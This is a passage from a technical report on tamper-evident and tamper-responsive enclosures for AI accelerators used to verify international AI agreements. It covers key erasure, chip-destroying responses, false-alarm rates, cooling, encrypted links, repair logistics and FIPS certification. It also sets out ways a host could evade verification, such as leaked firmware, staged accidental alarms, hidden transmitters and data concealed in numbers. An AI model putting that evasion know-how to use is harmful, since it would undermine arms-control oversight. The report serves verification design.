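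The response also becomes more severe as the reading worsens. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* lists the limits for the temperature inside the card. The module issues a warning at 75 degrees Celsius and stops at 80 until it has cooled. Above 88 it also erases its temporary memory, and by default an officer has to clear the alarm before normal work resumes.

A verifier could not adopt this arrangement unchanged, because the officer works for the owner. A host could open the enclosure, alter the hardware and clear the alarm itself. For an accelerator under an agreement, the verifier would have to consent before the alarm could be cleared. One workable version would immediately erase the signing key, so that an intruder could not get it, and bar the accelerator from certified work. An inspector who found the enclosure intact could then authorise a new key, and the host could return the accelerator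 to certified work.

The designer must also choose which events erase keys. Schoeneman's seals let the user select them, and he warns that a poor choice can cause information to be destroyed too early or not at all. If the only copy of the past year's usage records is in the memory that the alarm wipes, a host with something to hide could set off the alarm on purpose and blame an accident. Storing signed copies elsewhere would remove most of that temptation.

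An accelerator that has lost its keys can still compute, but it would be partly isolated. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors encrypt the traffic between accelerators and send it only to approved devices, so an accelerator without keys could not join a cluster of intact ones. This would hinder a host that opened a few enclosures, but a host that opened thousands could bypass the guarantee processors and connect the accelerators to one another.

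### Can a lost key keep a chip switched off?

Losing the key would have a greater effect if the chip could not start without it. The maker could use the key from a PUF enclosure to encrypt the accelerator's firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. Cutting the enclosure would then leave the firmware unreadable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists related options, such as deleting the key that a GPU needs to boot or the calibration constants for its input and output circuits.

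This approach is attractive because it needs no destructive parts and can recover from some false alarms. If heat or electrical noise spoils a measurement, the device can try again later, since an undamaged enclosure should still produce the right key.

Petrie and Aarne doubt that it would hold against a sophisticated adversary. An attacker needs to acquire the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A state planning to leave an agreement might have years to obtain a copy. Each device has its own signing key, however, so an attacker who wanted to impersonate 100,000 devices would have to extract 100,000 keys, each before the enclosure erased it. Erasing keys therefore protects a device's own secrets much better than it prevents the use of the chip.

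Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with the maker's tuning procedure could also get round the loss of calibration constants. Although the constants can differ from chip to chip, the attacker has to steal the procedure only once. Secure boot, which checks that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, would not help either, because a leaked copy of the genuine firmware would carry that signature.

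A stronger design would build a permanent check value into each chip so that the chip accepted only firmware encrypted with its original key. An attacker would then have to alter the circuits of every chip or find a flaw in the check that worked on all of them. This would raise the attacker's cost per chip, but the check could not be added to existing chips.

As a makeshift measure for early systems, Petrie and colleagues propose that a machine wipe its memory and, optionally, its boot ROM, which holds the first instructions a chip runs, if sensors detect unauthorised access. The measure would inconvenience a thief with a few stolen machines. A state could presumably restore the instructions from a copy, so the objection to relying on secret firmware also applies here.

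### Disabling the accelerator for good

Permanently disabling a chip avoids the problem of the leaked copy because it damages the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips with this feature tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in. It rates their feasibility as medium and gives a time frame of one to five years.

Disablement could also work in hidden data centres, where no inspector would see a broken seal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that chips that resisted tampering and blocked forbidden work would constrain a host even in an undeclared cluster. It adds that the idea faces major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

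Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator:

- **Stored charge.** Large capacitors charge up during normal operation. When the alarm goes off, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage that permanently damages them. This takes fairly simple additional circuits and no change to the main chip, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for existing hardware.
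- **Antifuses.** An antifuse is a tiny one-time switch that starts open and closes permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only if they are in a particular pattern. An alarm would close many of them at once. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be highly effective, but the maker must include it from the start.
- **Reactive material.** A small electrical pulse ignites a material on the chip's surface, and the heat destroys the circuits below. Petrie and Aarne call this more experimental. It would not require new circuits in the chip, but someone would have to apply it beneath the cooling hardware, which is probably easier in a factory than in a working data centre.

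Antifuses would take years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that features built into accelerators would displace older hardware in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. Capacitors could arrive sooner, but they gradually lose their charge when the power is off, so a host might unplug the machine and wait for them to drain. To prevent this, a battery could keep the capacitors charged, or the enclosure could fire them before the charge ran too low. With the second solution, a long power cut could destroy every accelerator in the building.

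*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, presents experiments that physically destroyed GPUs, though results varied with placement and some attempts left the chip intact. The talk recommends using the method now but leaves for future work the containment needed to handle and transport such a device without a licence. Until someone solves these safety and licensing problems, the method is poorly suited to a building where technicians service machines every day.

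### What false alarms would cost

Petrie and Aarne ask that false alarms be rare but give no figure, so any calculation must assume a rate. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 enclosures and every alarm destroys the hardware inside. If each enclosure averages one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation, the fleet loses the hardware in 100 enclosures a year. If the average is one per 10 years, it loses the hardware in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the total.

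If the response is reversible, the same alarms lead to inspections, about two a week at the lower rate and about 27 a day at the higher one. The higher rate would be a heavy burden, but the host would keep its hardware.

Even harmless alarms interrupt work. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 accelerators, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If each accelerator had its own enclosure, the lower assumed false-alarm rate would have added about two more interruptions in that time, and the higher rate about 237. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns that a false-alarm rate that seems small for one chip can cause real trouble in a cluster of thousands.

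Frequent false alarms also make real tampering easier to hide. Suppose a host opens 100 enclosures in a year and reports each alarm as an accident. In the fleet that normally has 100 false alarms, the total doubles, and the verifier will notice. In the fleet that normally has 10,000, the total rises by 1 per cent. The yearly number would vary by about that much by chance (the square root of 10,000 is 100), so the verifier could not detect the break-ins by counting alarms.

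A tester would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example 3,000 enclosures running for a year, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a design's false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 enclosure-years. The ten-day trial of radio sensing in a working server covered less than 0.03 enclosure-years.

Many false alarms could also happen at once. Thales' list of "hard" tamper events includes excessive heat, excessive voltage and the failure of a clock component, all of which can happen without an intruder. A failed cooling system could push a hall of machines past their temperature limit within minutes, and a fleet with an excellent record over several years could lose thousands of accelerators in an afternoon.

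### Sabotage through the response

If heat or a power fault can set off a destructive response, a saboteur could make the enclosures destroy their contents by attacking the cooling or electricity supply. With a reversible response, the same attack would cause an expensive stoppage, but inspectors could then return the undamaged machines to service.

The trigger might also be built in from the start. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could introduce a backdoor that disrupts accelerators on a particular signal or at a set time. The backdoor could also cause small, unpredictable errors that slow a rival's AI development, much as the Stuxnet malware interfered with Iran's uranium centrifuges. A built-in means of destroying the chip makes a hidden trigger far more damaging, though how rival states could check that a device has no such backdoor is a separate problem.

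Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the detection and response circuits separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This should block an attack through a network connection or a malicious software update. The separation would not stop a hidden timer in the response circuit, or someone who turned off the cooling.

Adding sensors also increases false alarms if each sensor can trigger the response independently, as Petrie and Aarne want, because one faulty sensor can then destroy an accelerator. Five sensors that each give one false alarm per 1,000 years would together produce about one every 200 years, or 500 ruined units a year in the fleet of 100,000. Requiring two sensors to agree would make false alarms much rarer, provided that heat or some other common cause did not affect both, but an intrusion that disturbed only one sensor would not trigger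 the response.

A staged response would ease this conflict. A single alarm could erase the keys and halt the accelerator until an inspection, while the enclosure would destroy the accelerator only if two sensors of different kinds both detected tampering. The first stage is enough for an agreement that relies on verification alone, and the destructive parts would add danger for little benefit. They become relevant only if the limits must bind a host that has openly left the agreement. Each state would then have to allow its own data centres to contain devices that could destroy much of its computing power.

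## Where should the boundary go around hardware that must be cooled, connected and repaired?

The enclosure could surround a single chip or an entire building. A small enclosure limits how many accelerators a false alarm can take out of service or an intruder can reach with one break-in, but a lot of heat and data must pass through its wall. A large one keeps most of the data inside, but it contains so many parts that one will soon need repair, and some repairs require opening the wall the verifier relies on.

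### From chip to building

Petrie and Aarne think enclosures around trays or racks would be faster to design and deploy than covers for individual chips, especially if they match standard tray or rack dimensions. Larger enclosures don't have to be tailored to one accelerator's package, power supply and cooling. They propose a project to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI hardware, which would take 2 to 10 person-years and give usable results within one to three years. Protection inside the chip package would take longer, because it requires new chip designs and older chips would then have to fall out of use.

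Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discuss three of the larger sizes: pods, data centres built into shipping containers, and ordinary data centres. They use "pod" for any group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together, so a 72-accelerator rack counts as one. They like this size because developers already organise the training and running of models around such groups, so a gateway machine at the enclosure wall could record what enters and leaves.

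The table compares six sizes of enclosure, using NVIDIA's current hardware. The surface areas are rough estimates from typical dimensions, and the times for boards, pods and buildings are extrapolated from Petrie and Aarne's reasoning. Some of the racks in NVIDIA's 40-rack pod contain no accelerators. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, lists 3.6 exaflops per rack, so the pod's 60 exaflops would take 16 or 17 racks, or roughly 1,200 accelerators.

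| Boundary | Accelerators inside, all exposed by one breach | Surface to protect | Openings | Likely time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 0.02 m² or less | Thousands of electrical contacts; heat leaves through the top | About 4 to 8 years, until new designs displace older chips |
| Board | 2 | About 0.3 m² | Coolant, power, interconnect and network connectors | A few years, with a separate cover for each model |
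| Tray | 4 | About 0.8 m² | The same for two boards, plus a management link | 1 to 3 years for tamper evidence |
| Rack | 72 | About 9 m² | Two large coolant pipes, power feeds, dozens of network cables | 1 to 3 years for tamper evidence |
| Pod | Roughly 1,200 | Several hundred m² | Pipes, power, network trunks and at least one door | 1 to 3 years, as a guarded room |
| Building | Often tens of thousands | Tens of thousands of m² | Doors, loading bays, ducts, cables and a daily flow of people | Probably soonest, with existing inspection methods |

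Suppose a host has 100,000 accelerators and wants to alter 10,000 of them. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, the host has to open and repair 10,000 enclosures without leaving a trace. If each enclosure holds a whole rack, it has to do this to about 140. Either way, it opens a tenth of the enclosures, so a random sample of a given size is equally likely to include an opened one. But the host can put far more skill and time into each of 140 repairs than into each of 10,000. Rack enclosures also help the verifier, which can examine all 1,400 or so in a year at a rate of four a day, while single-chip enclosures would require 274 a day.

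A large enclosure also has more room to hide things. To show that a data centre communicates only through monitored cables, a host has to convince the verifier that nothing else in the building can transmit. Harack and colleagues observe that this becomes harder as transmitters get smaller, along with the drones that might carry them in. Technicians also work inside the building every day, whereas a sealed tray has little empty space and nobody regularly works inside it.

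For military hardware, whose location a state will want to keep secret, Harack and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around a shipping container. Inspectors from both sides would examine the equipment in a shared facility and close the container. The host could then take it anywhere, while the container sent signed reports through the host's own network. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection. They call the idea highly speculative and worry, among other things, that every repair might also require a trip back to the facility.

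### Letting the heat out

The HSMs that banks use are sealed boxes that use modest amounts of power. NVIDIA's B200, the accelerator Petrie and Aarne use as their example, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The rating of its successor, Rubin, has reportedly risen from 1,800 to 2,300 watts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*). NVIDIA lists the thermal design power of a Vera Rubin rack as 227 kilowatts, about the heat of a hundred electric kettles.

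Liquid carries all of this away. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an NVIDIA blog post, writes that the Rubin generation has no fans anywhere and accepts coolant at up to 45 degrees Celsius. On the Chinese technology site IT168, Zhong (2026), in *英伟达Rubin平台实现100%全液冷*, reports that the coolant leaves at about 55 degrees. These figures determine how much liquid has to cross the wall of a rack enclosure. If P is the heat, c the heat that a cubic metre of coolant absorbs per degree (about 4 million joules) and ΔT the rise in temperature, the flow is

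P / (c × ΔT) = 227,000 / (4,000,000 × 10) ≈ 0.0057 cubic metres per second

That is 5.7 litres a second. At 2 metres per second, this flow needs supply and return pipes that are each 6 centimetres wide. A tray gives off around 12 kilowatts and needs pipes about 1.4 centimetres wide. By comparison, a good security mesh detects a hole 0.3 millimetres wide.

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to get heat across the boundary.

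**A thin layer under the cold plate.** The cold plate is the metal block through which coolant flows on top of the chip. If the secure layer lies between the two, all the plumbing stays outside, and technicians can service it without opening anything. But the layer has to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across it is

ΔT = q × t / k

where q is the heat flow per square metre, t the thickness and k the thermal conductivity of the material. Suppose 2,000 watts pass through 20 square centimetres, so that q is a million watts per square metre. A plastic film a quarter of a millimetre thick, like the PUF cover that Immler and colleagues built, has a k of about 0.2 and would need a difference of 1,250 degrees. The chip would burn out long before that. In silicon or a heat-conducting ceramic, with a k of 100 or more, the difference is at most 2.5 degrees, plus a little at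 each surface where two materials meet. The layer is therefore feasible only as a new kind of mesh, made of different materials from those in existing covers.

**Running cooling pipes through the enclosure wall** suits trays and racks and leaves the cooling system almost unchanged. The pipes are the weak point because they are wide enough to admit tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the opening with a protective layer that lets liquid through. This layer would resist the flow and could clog, so it would need maintenance.

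**A closed loop with a heat exchanger at the wall** avoids the need for a coolant opening. One body of liquid circulates inside the enclosure and another outside, and heat passes between them through metal plates, which need sensors like the rest of the wall. The design requires a pump inside the enclosure, which may fail, and the outside water must be colder than the coolant supplied to the chips. If the exchanger needs a difference of 5 degrees, the outside water has to arrive at 40 degrees to supply the chips at 45, which loses some of the energy saving that Parker advertises.

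**Metal foam for air.** An air-cooled machine needs much larger openings than a liquid-cooled one. A server that gives off 10 kilowatts and warms the air by 15 degrees draws in more than half a cubic metre every second. For the older, air-cooled accelerators that an agreement would also have to cover, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio signals to check that the foam's shape has not changed. The newest racks don't need the foam, and radio sensing should be easier in them because they lack the fans that disturbed it in tests by Staat and colleagues.

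Warm coolant also affects the sensors. Liquid at 55 degrees is close to the upper temperature limit of the PUF cover, and some security modules are rated only for much lower temperatures. Sensors near an accelerator would therefore have to tolerate more heat than the sensors in many existing products, as well as a swing of perhaps 30 degrees whenever the machine stops and cools.

### Protecting the links that leave

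The enclosure does not protect the part of a cable that lies outside the boundary. An intruder there could copy a model's weights in transit, alter messages, or connect an undeclared machine to the cluster. Encryption makes the copied data useless. Authentication, which checks that a message came unaltered from a particular sender, lets the receiver reject altered messages and messages from undeclared machines.

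Links inside the boundary need neither for the verifier's purposes, so the size of the enclosure determines how much data needs this treatment. The 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack share 260 terabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, according to NVIDIA, or 3.6 for each accelerator. If the boundary is the rack, all of that stays inside, and only the traffic through the network cards leaves, at most 14.4 terabytes per second for the whole rack. If the boundary is the tray, each tray's four accelerators alone send and receive 14.4 terabytes per second across the boundary, because the switches that join the accelerators are in other trays.

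Petrie and Aarne describe how sealed devices would set up a protected cluster:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. It can use a stored table, or ask an outside authority, which then learns the layout of the cluster and can refuse permission.
3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends this key to the approved recipients, encrypted so that only they can read it.
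4. The recipients decrypt the key and use it to read and check what arrives.

A host could thus prove that a training run used only an approved set of accelerators, since no others could read the traffic. The scheme gives each sender a single key for all its recipients, because AI work often involves sending the same data to many devices. An intruder who breaks into one enclosure therefore gets the keys of every device that sends data to it, including devices outside it, and could read or imitate their messages. Petrie and Aarne would limit the imitation by having each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with a private key that it never shares. Network switches that perform calculations on passing data, such as adding up results, would have to decrypt it, so they would need guarantee processors and enclosures too.

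### The interlock and its speed

Encryption protects the data, but a guarantee processor must be able to read it to check the work. In the preferred flexHEG design, the processor sits on the data path, as what Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. If all data and instructions reach the accelerator through the interlock, the accelerator's maker need not reveal how the chip works inside, and the host cannot easily send the guarantee processor anything different from what the accelerator receives. But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic, and each new generation of accelerators requires it to be faster.

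| Data path, per accelerator | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| To its own memory | About 3 TB/s | 22.2 TB/s |
| To other accelerators over the interconnect | 0.9 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| To the wider network | 0.128 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 basic operations. On an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, protecting the memory traffic would take about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power, the interconnect 3 per cent and the wider network 0.5 per cent. At the same rate per byte, protecting Rubin's interconnect would take 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a seventh of an H100's capacity. Dedicated circuits are better suited to this work. They usually use AES-GCM, which combines the data with pseudo-random bits that the circuit can prepare in advance, so encryption adds almost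 no delay.

Rubin racks already encrypt these links as part of NVIDIA's confidential computing, so the speed is attainable. A verifier would still lack control over the keys, which a flexHEG would give to its guarantee processor.

The easiest place for an interlock is the network card, where the traffic is slowest. Another manufacturer can supply the card, as Amazon does for its own racks, and current cards already contain encryption circuits and small processors. But an interlock there cannot monitor traffic between accelerators in the same rack. Hashrate Index, a data site, lists a Vera Rubin rack at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ low-precision training operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, one rack would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, three times the amount above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. This comparison overstates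 the rack's capacity, because four-bit operations are less precise than those used to train most earlier models. Even so, a guarantee processor that monitored only the rack's outside connections could miss a substantial training run.

Petrie and Aarne propose letting the network card read the accelerator's memory directly. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify these readings as they pass through other components. An enclosure around the whole rack would make this harder, since the attacker would have to get through it to reach those components.

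For larger enclosures, Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to log every exchange inside a pod and would monitor its gateway instead. A second gateway at the edge of the building would record the same data, so a host would have to defeat both to send something out unnoticed. They also propose hardware that encrypts everything leaving the building with one key from each side, so neither side could read it alone. These measures would not reveal what the data means, and a host could still hide information in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers.

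### How often does something break?

An enclosure that nobody may open is practical only if its contents rarely need attention. The best-known evidence comes from the 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classes 47 of the 466 interruptions as planned, for instance for firmware upgrades, and 419 as unexpected. The itemised causes do add up to 419, although the share printed for faulty GPUs, 30.1 per cent, is too low for the 148 cases listed. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, or some 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. With 16,384 accelerators, the yearly rate per accelerator is

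λ = 327 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.135

or one fault per accelerator every seven and a half years. If faults strike independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a group of n accelerators gets through a year without one is exp(−λn).

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Hardware again caused 78 per cent of them, which works out to 0.082 hardware faults per accelerator-year, assuming eight accelerators per server. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s. That is 0.22 per accelerator-year, with a wide margin of error because there were so few failures.

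| Faults counted | Yearly rate per accelerator | Fault-free year, 1 accelerator | 8 accelerators | 72 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, hardware | 0.135 | 87% | 34% | 0.006% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, hardware | 0.082 | 92% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Lablup, all failures | 0.22 | 80% | 17% | 0.00001% |
| A tenth of the Llama 3 rate | 0.0135 | 99% | 90% | 38% |

Based on the figures in the first three rows, almost every sealed rack would have a fault within a year. Newer clusters are not clearly more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which works out to 0.29 per accelerator-year from all causes. That is nearly three times the rate in their smaller run.

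The assumption that faults are independent is wrong, and this affects the estimates. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for such clusters, cites studies in which systematic faults were orders of magnitude more common than random ones. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training jobs, often because operators suspected a server of being slow. If 5 per cent of servers caused half of all faults, the chance of a fault-free year for a group of eight would rise from 34 to 54 per cent at the Llama 3 rate. For a group of 72 it would still be only about 0.4 per cent. Because faults are concentrated in a few servers, a cheap precaution would be to run the machines hard for some weeks before sealing them and reject the bad ones.

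### Which faults need a screwdriver?

The last row of the table assumes that only one hardware fault in ten requires someone to open the enclosure. The true share is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is well below 100%. In ten of Lablup's 17 failures, the GPU produced an error code. The listed remedy was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. None of these involves touching the hardware, although Lablup elsewhere classifies the fault in the two reboot cases as one for the vendor's support staff.

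Salpekar and colleagues found that reboots usually fixed operating-system faults, and they traced many storage-drive failures to a bug in the drives' firmware. They also traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, so interruptions can far outnumber the machines that need repair.

Automation can restart a training job on other machines while the faulty one waits for a technician. So although Meta's Llama 3 training needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, the hardware may have needed repair more often. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent per month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

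Designers can reduce how often the enclosure must be opened by leaving some failure-prone parts outside it. In Salpekar and colleagues' list of 678 interruptions, storage drives caused 30, and network switches and cables caused 36. These parts can stay outside if the data that reaches them is encrypted, except for switches that have to compute on that data. The accelerator's memory, the largest cause with 155, must stay inside because it is in the same package as the chip.

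### Spares and supervised repairs

A rack could also keep working after some of its accelerators fail. Petrie and Aarne compare this with solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace regions that wear out. They expect tolerating failures to be simpler in NVIDIA's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's, where the accelerators form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

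Suppose hardware faults occur at the Llama 3 rate and one in ten permanently disables an accelerator. A rack of 72 accelerators would lose about four in four years. If the operator needs only 64, the rack has a 98 per cent chance of still having enough after four years without anyone opening it. If the operator needs 68, the chance falls to 65 per cent. These figures leave out failures in parts that many accelerators share. A failed pump inside a closed cooling loop would stop the entire rack, however many spare accelerators it had.

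Spare servers can also be taken up by other uses. Lablup's cluster had 3 spares for 60 servers in use, but operators often kept suspect machines among the spares by giving them small jobs. When another server failed, there might be too few servers left to restart the 60-server job.

Enclosures will sometimes have to be opened, and Petrie and Aarne want rules for this so that a host cannot disguise tampering as maintenance. Harack and colleagues would have an inspector from the verifier oversee any replacement inside a pod, but they leave open how much time this would take. At the Llama 3 rate of hardware faults, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 37 supervised repairs a day if every fault required one, and about four a day if one in ten did. In either case, inspectors would need to live near the site.

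Waiting for a verifier could easily take longer than the repair. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators in which the average time to return a faulty server to service fell from 55 hours to 5 over several months of 2025. Outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repairs, and a verifier's schedule would add another. Paperwork can also delay a server's return. In Lablup's cluster, operators replaced some hardware without renewing its software licences, so the servers could not rejoin and attempts to restart training failed for hours. A repaired accelerator under an agreement would need new keys and an updated entry in the register before it could work with the others.

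Putting sealed trays inside a monitored rack would make many repairs less intrusive. NVIDIA already builds the rack from modular trays without internal cables, and Hashrate Index puts the time to swap one at about five minutes. An inspector could watch a technician replace a faulty tray with a sealed spare while the other 17 trays stayed closed. The faulty tray would go to a workshop where both sides could be present when it was opened. The rack's outer wall would protect the links between trays except during a swap, so the operator would have to stop the rack for the swap or encrypt those links as well.

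The inspectors would also have to track the accelerators that are removed. A host could report healthy accelerators as broken and take them to a hidden data centre. Even if only one fault in ten led to a replacement, about 1,350 accelerators would leave a fleet of 100,000 each year, enough to fill 19 racks. The verifier would therefore have to see each discarded accelerator destroyed, or keep it in joint storage.

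## How mature is the technology in banking, payment and military equipment?

Banks have kept cryptographic keys in sealed computers for decades, shops take card payments on sealed terminals, and armed forces protect the electronics in weapons that they may lose in battle or sell abroad. Designers of enclosures for AI hardware can therefore start from products that manufacturers already ship, maintain and submit for testing. But almost all of these products are small, produce little heat and exchange little data with the outside, and very few models offer the strongest protection.

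### Inside a bank's security module

A hardware security module (HSM) uses cryptographic keys on behalf of other machines without revealing them. For example, when a customer types a PIN into a cash machine, the bank's server can pass the encrypted PIN to the HSM, which checks it and reports only whether it is correct. Anyone who copied the keys could decrypt the PINs, so the maker puts the processor and memory inside an enclosure that detects attempts to break in.

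IBM has sold tamper-resistant security modules since the 1990s. Its 4758 card was the first product to reach the highest level of the US government's standard for commercial security devices, according to Tech Monitor. The later 4769 and 4770 are also plug-in cards for servers. IBM publishes a security policy for each, which describes what the card protects and how it reacts to an attack.

Immler and colleagues examined an older model, the 4765. A flexible plastic envelope wraps around its circuit board to protect it from attack on every side. The envelope's mesh has four layers of tracks with no visible gaps, and the tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 millimetres apart. An opaque resin that is hard to remove with tools or solvents surrounds the package. Additional sensors react to changes such as light getting inside.

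IBM (2021) describes two kinds of alarm in its security policy for the 4769 card. A "soft" alarm leaves the secrets intact and holds the card in reset until conditions return to normal. A "hard" alarm erases the most valuable secrets in less than a thousandth of a second, and the card never works again.

| Reading | Soft alarm: the card pauses | Hard alarm: the card is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature inside | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C |
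| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Mesh | None | Any cut or short circuit |
| Settings of the alarm circuit | None | Any attempt to change them |

A very fast change in temperature also counts as a hard alarm, as does a flat battery. The card first warns the owner that the battery is low, at 2.75 volts according to IBM's manual, which leaves some time to replace it.

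The alarm can work this fast because it has very little to erase. The IBM 4770 stores its long-term private keys encrypted in ordinary flash memory (IBM, 2023). The key that decrypts them is in a small battery-powered memory, and clearing that memory makes everything in the flash unreadable. The same arrangement would work for an accelerator's usage records or a model's weights, however large, because the alarm would still have to erase only one short key.

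Other features of the IBM 4769 suit banks better than they would suit states under a treaty. IBM holds the highest of three officer roles on the card and can sign new firmware for it. IBM can also issue a command, made for one particular card, that triggers the tamper response and destroys that card's secrets, though it does not expect this command to be needed in a typical deployment. A bank can accept this arrangement because it chose IBM as its supplier, but a state would be reluctant to run its data centres on hardware that a foreign company could disable. The 4769 also has no maintenance mode, so an owner has to replace the whole card when it is faulty. That makes sense for one card in a server but not for a board with two accelerators.

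Supply is another weak point. The materials company Gore made the envelope used in the 4765 and many other systems, but in 2018 Immler and colleagues listed this type of product as discontinued. They warned that specialised manufacturing can leave buyers dependent on a single supplier. IBM presumably found another source, since its later cards still have a mesh envelope, but a programme that needed tens of thousands of large envelopes a year could not count on an existing market.

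### What the FIPS levels test

FIPS 140 is the American government's standard for devices and software that perform cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification scheme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and accredited private laboratories do the testing. The standard has four levels:

- **Level 1** requires approved cryptography but no special physical protection, so ordinary software can pass.
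- **Level 2** adds seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering.
- **Level 3** requires a strong case or hard resin, and a device that erases its keys when someone opens a cover or door.
- **Level 4** requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once. The device must also cope with abnormal temperatures and voltages, because an attacker might use them to disable its defences.

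For Level 4, the laboratory also checks whether the casing stays hard in extreme cold and heat. It tested IBM's 4770 at −42 and 93 degrees Celsius, just beyond the temperatures at which the card erases its secrets.

Two devices certified at the same level can differ a great deal. HP's Atalla module reached Level 4 with two covers clamped tightly onto the circuit board, so that prying them apart breaks several electrical contacts. The covers contain only a single loop of coarse mesh. HP also had a version certified at Level 3, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the Level 4 version also erases its keys at extreme temperatures.

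A certificate covers a particular version of the hardware running particular firmware. The base certificate for the 4769 excludes the operating system and applications, and the card no longer counts as validated once it runs them, so the certificate does not cover the card as a bank would use it. The policy for the 4770 includes both the operating system and the application that handles customers' keys.

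Both IBM policies have "N/A" under mitigation of other attacks, where a maker can claim defences that the older FIPS 140-2 standard does not require, such as protection against someone who deduces keys from a chip's power consumption. NIST and its Canadian partner state on their certificates that they have not tested reliability and give no warranty. A Level 4 certificate therefore contains no false-alarm rate, which an operator with 100,000 enclosures would need to know.

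The laboratory tests whether an intrusion destroys the keys before the intruder can get them. The main limitation for a verifier is that it does not test whether a well-equipped workshop could open thousands of units and close them again without leaving a trace, or estimate the cost per unit.

### The top certificates have expired

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and a New York company, Private Machines. NIST's records suggest that these were IBM's basic 4769, the 4769 and the 4770 each with an added layer of IBM software, and Private Machines' ENFORCER R1.

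None of these certificates is still current. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the basic 4769, has the status "historical". According to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, the ENFORCER's five-year validation ended on 23 May 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4558* and *Certificate #4553*, for the other two IBM cards, ended on 21 September 2026, when NIST retired all remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard that these devices had passed. The retirement was an administrative step and does not mean that anyone broke the devices.

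The replacement, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels but requires more at the highest, including protection against faults an attacker deliberately causes in the circuits. IBM has submitted two versions of the 4770, which were still under review on 30 November 2026, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Private Machines had a successor, the ENFORCER R2, waiting for review in September 2025 (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025)). It is not on the November 2026 review list or on NIST's *IUT list* of devices still in the laboratory. It may have passed or dropped out, or it may be one of the ten modules that NIST leaves off both lists. The number of current Level 4 certificates is very small and could be zero.

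Most buyers do not ask for Level 4. Level 3 is the usual requirement for the keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites and users, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. The Luna T7, an HSM that Thales TCT sells to the American government, was certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 in 2026.

Certification is also slow. FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, and NIST issued the first four certificates under it in December 2022, all for Apple software (atsec, *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates*, 2022). At the end of November 2026, 181 modules were awaiting a decision and another 226 were at testing laboratories. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar process for the guarantee processor. They also cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development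 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If certification took three years, the hardware could be close to obsolete by the time it passed.

### A certified server

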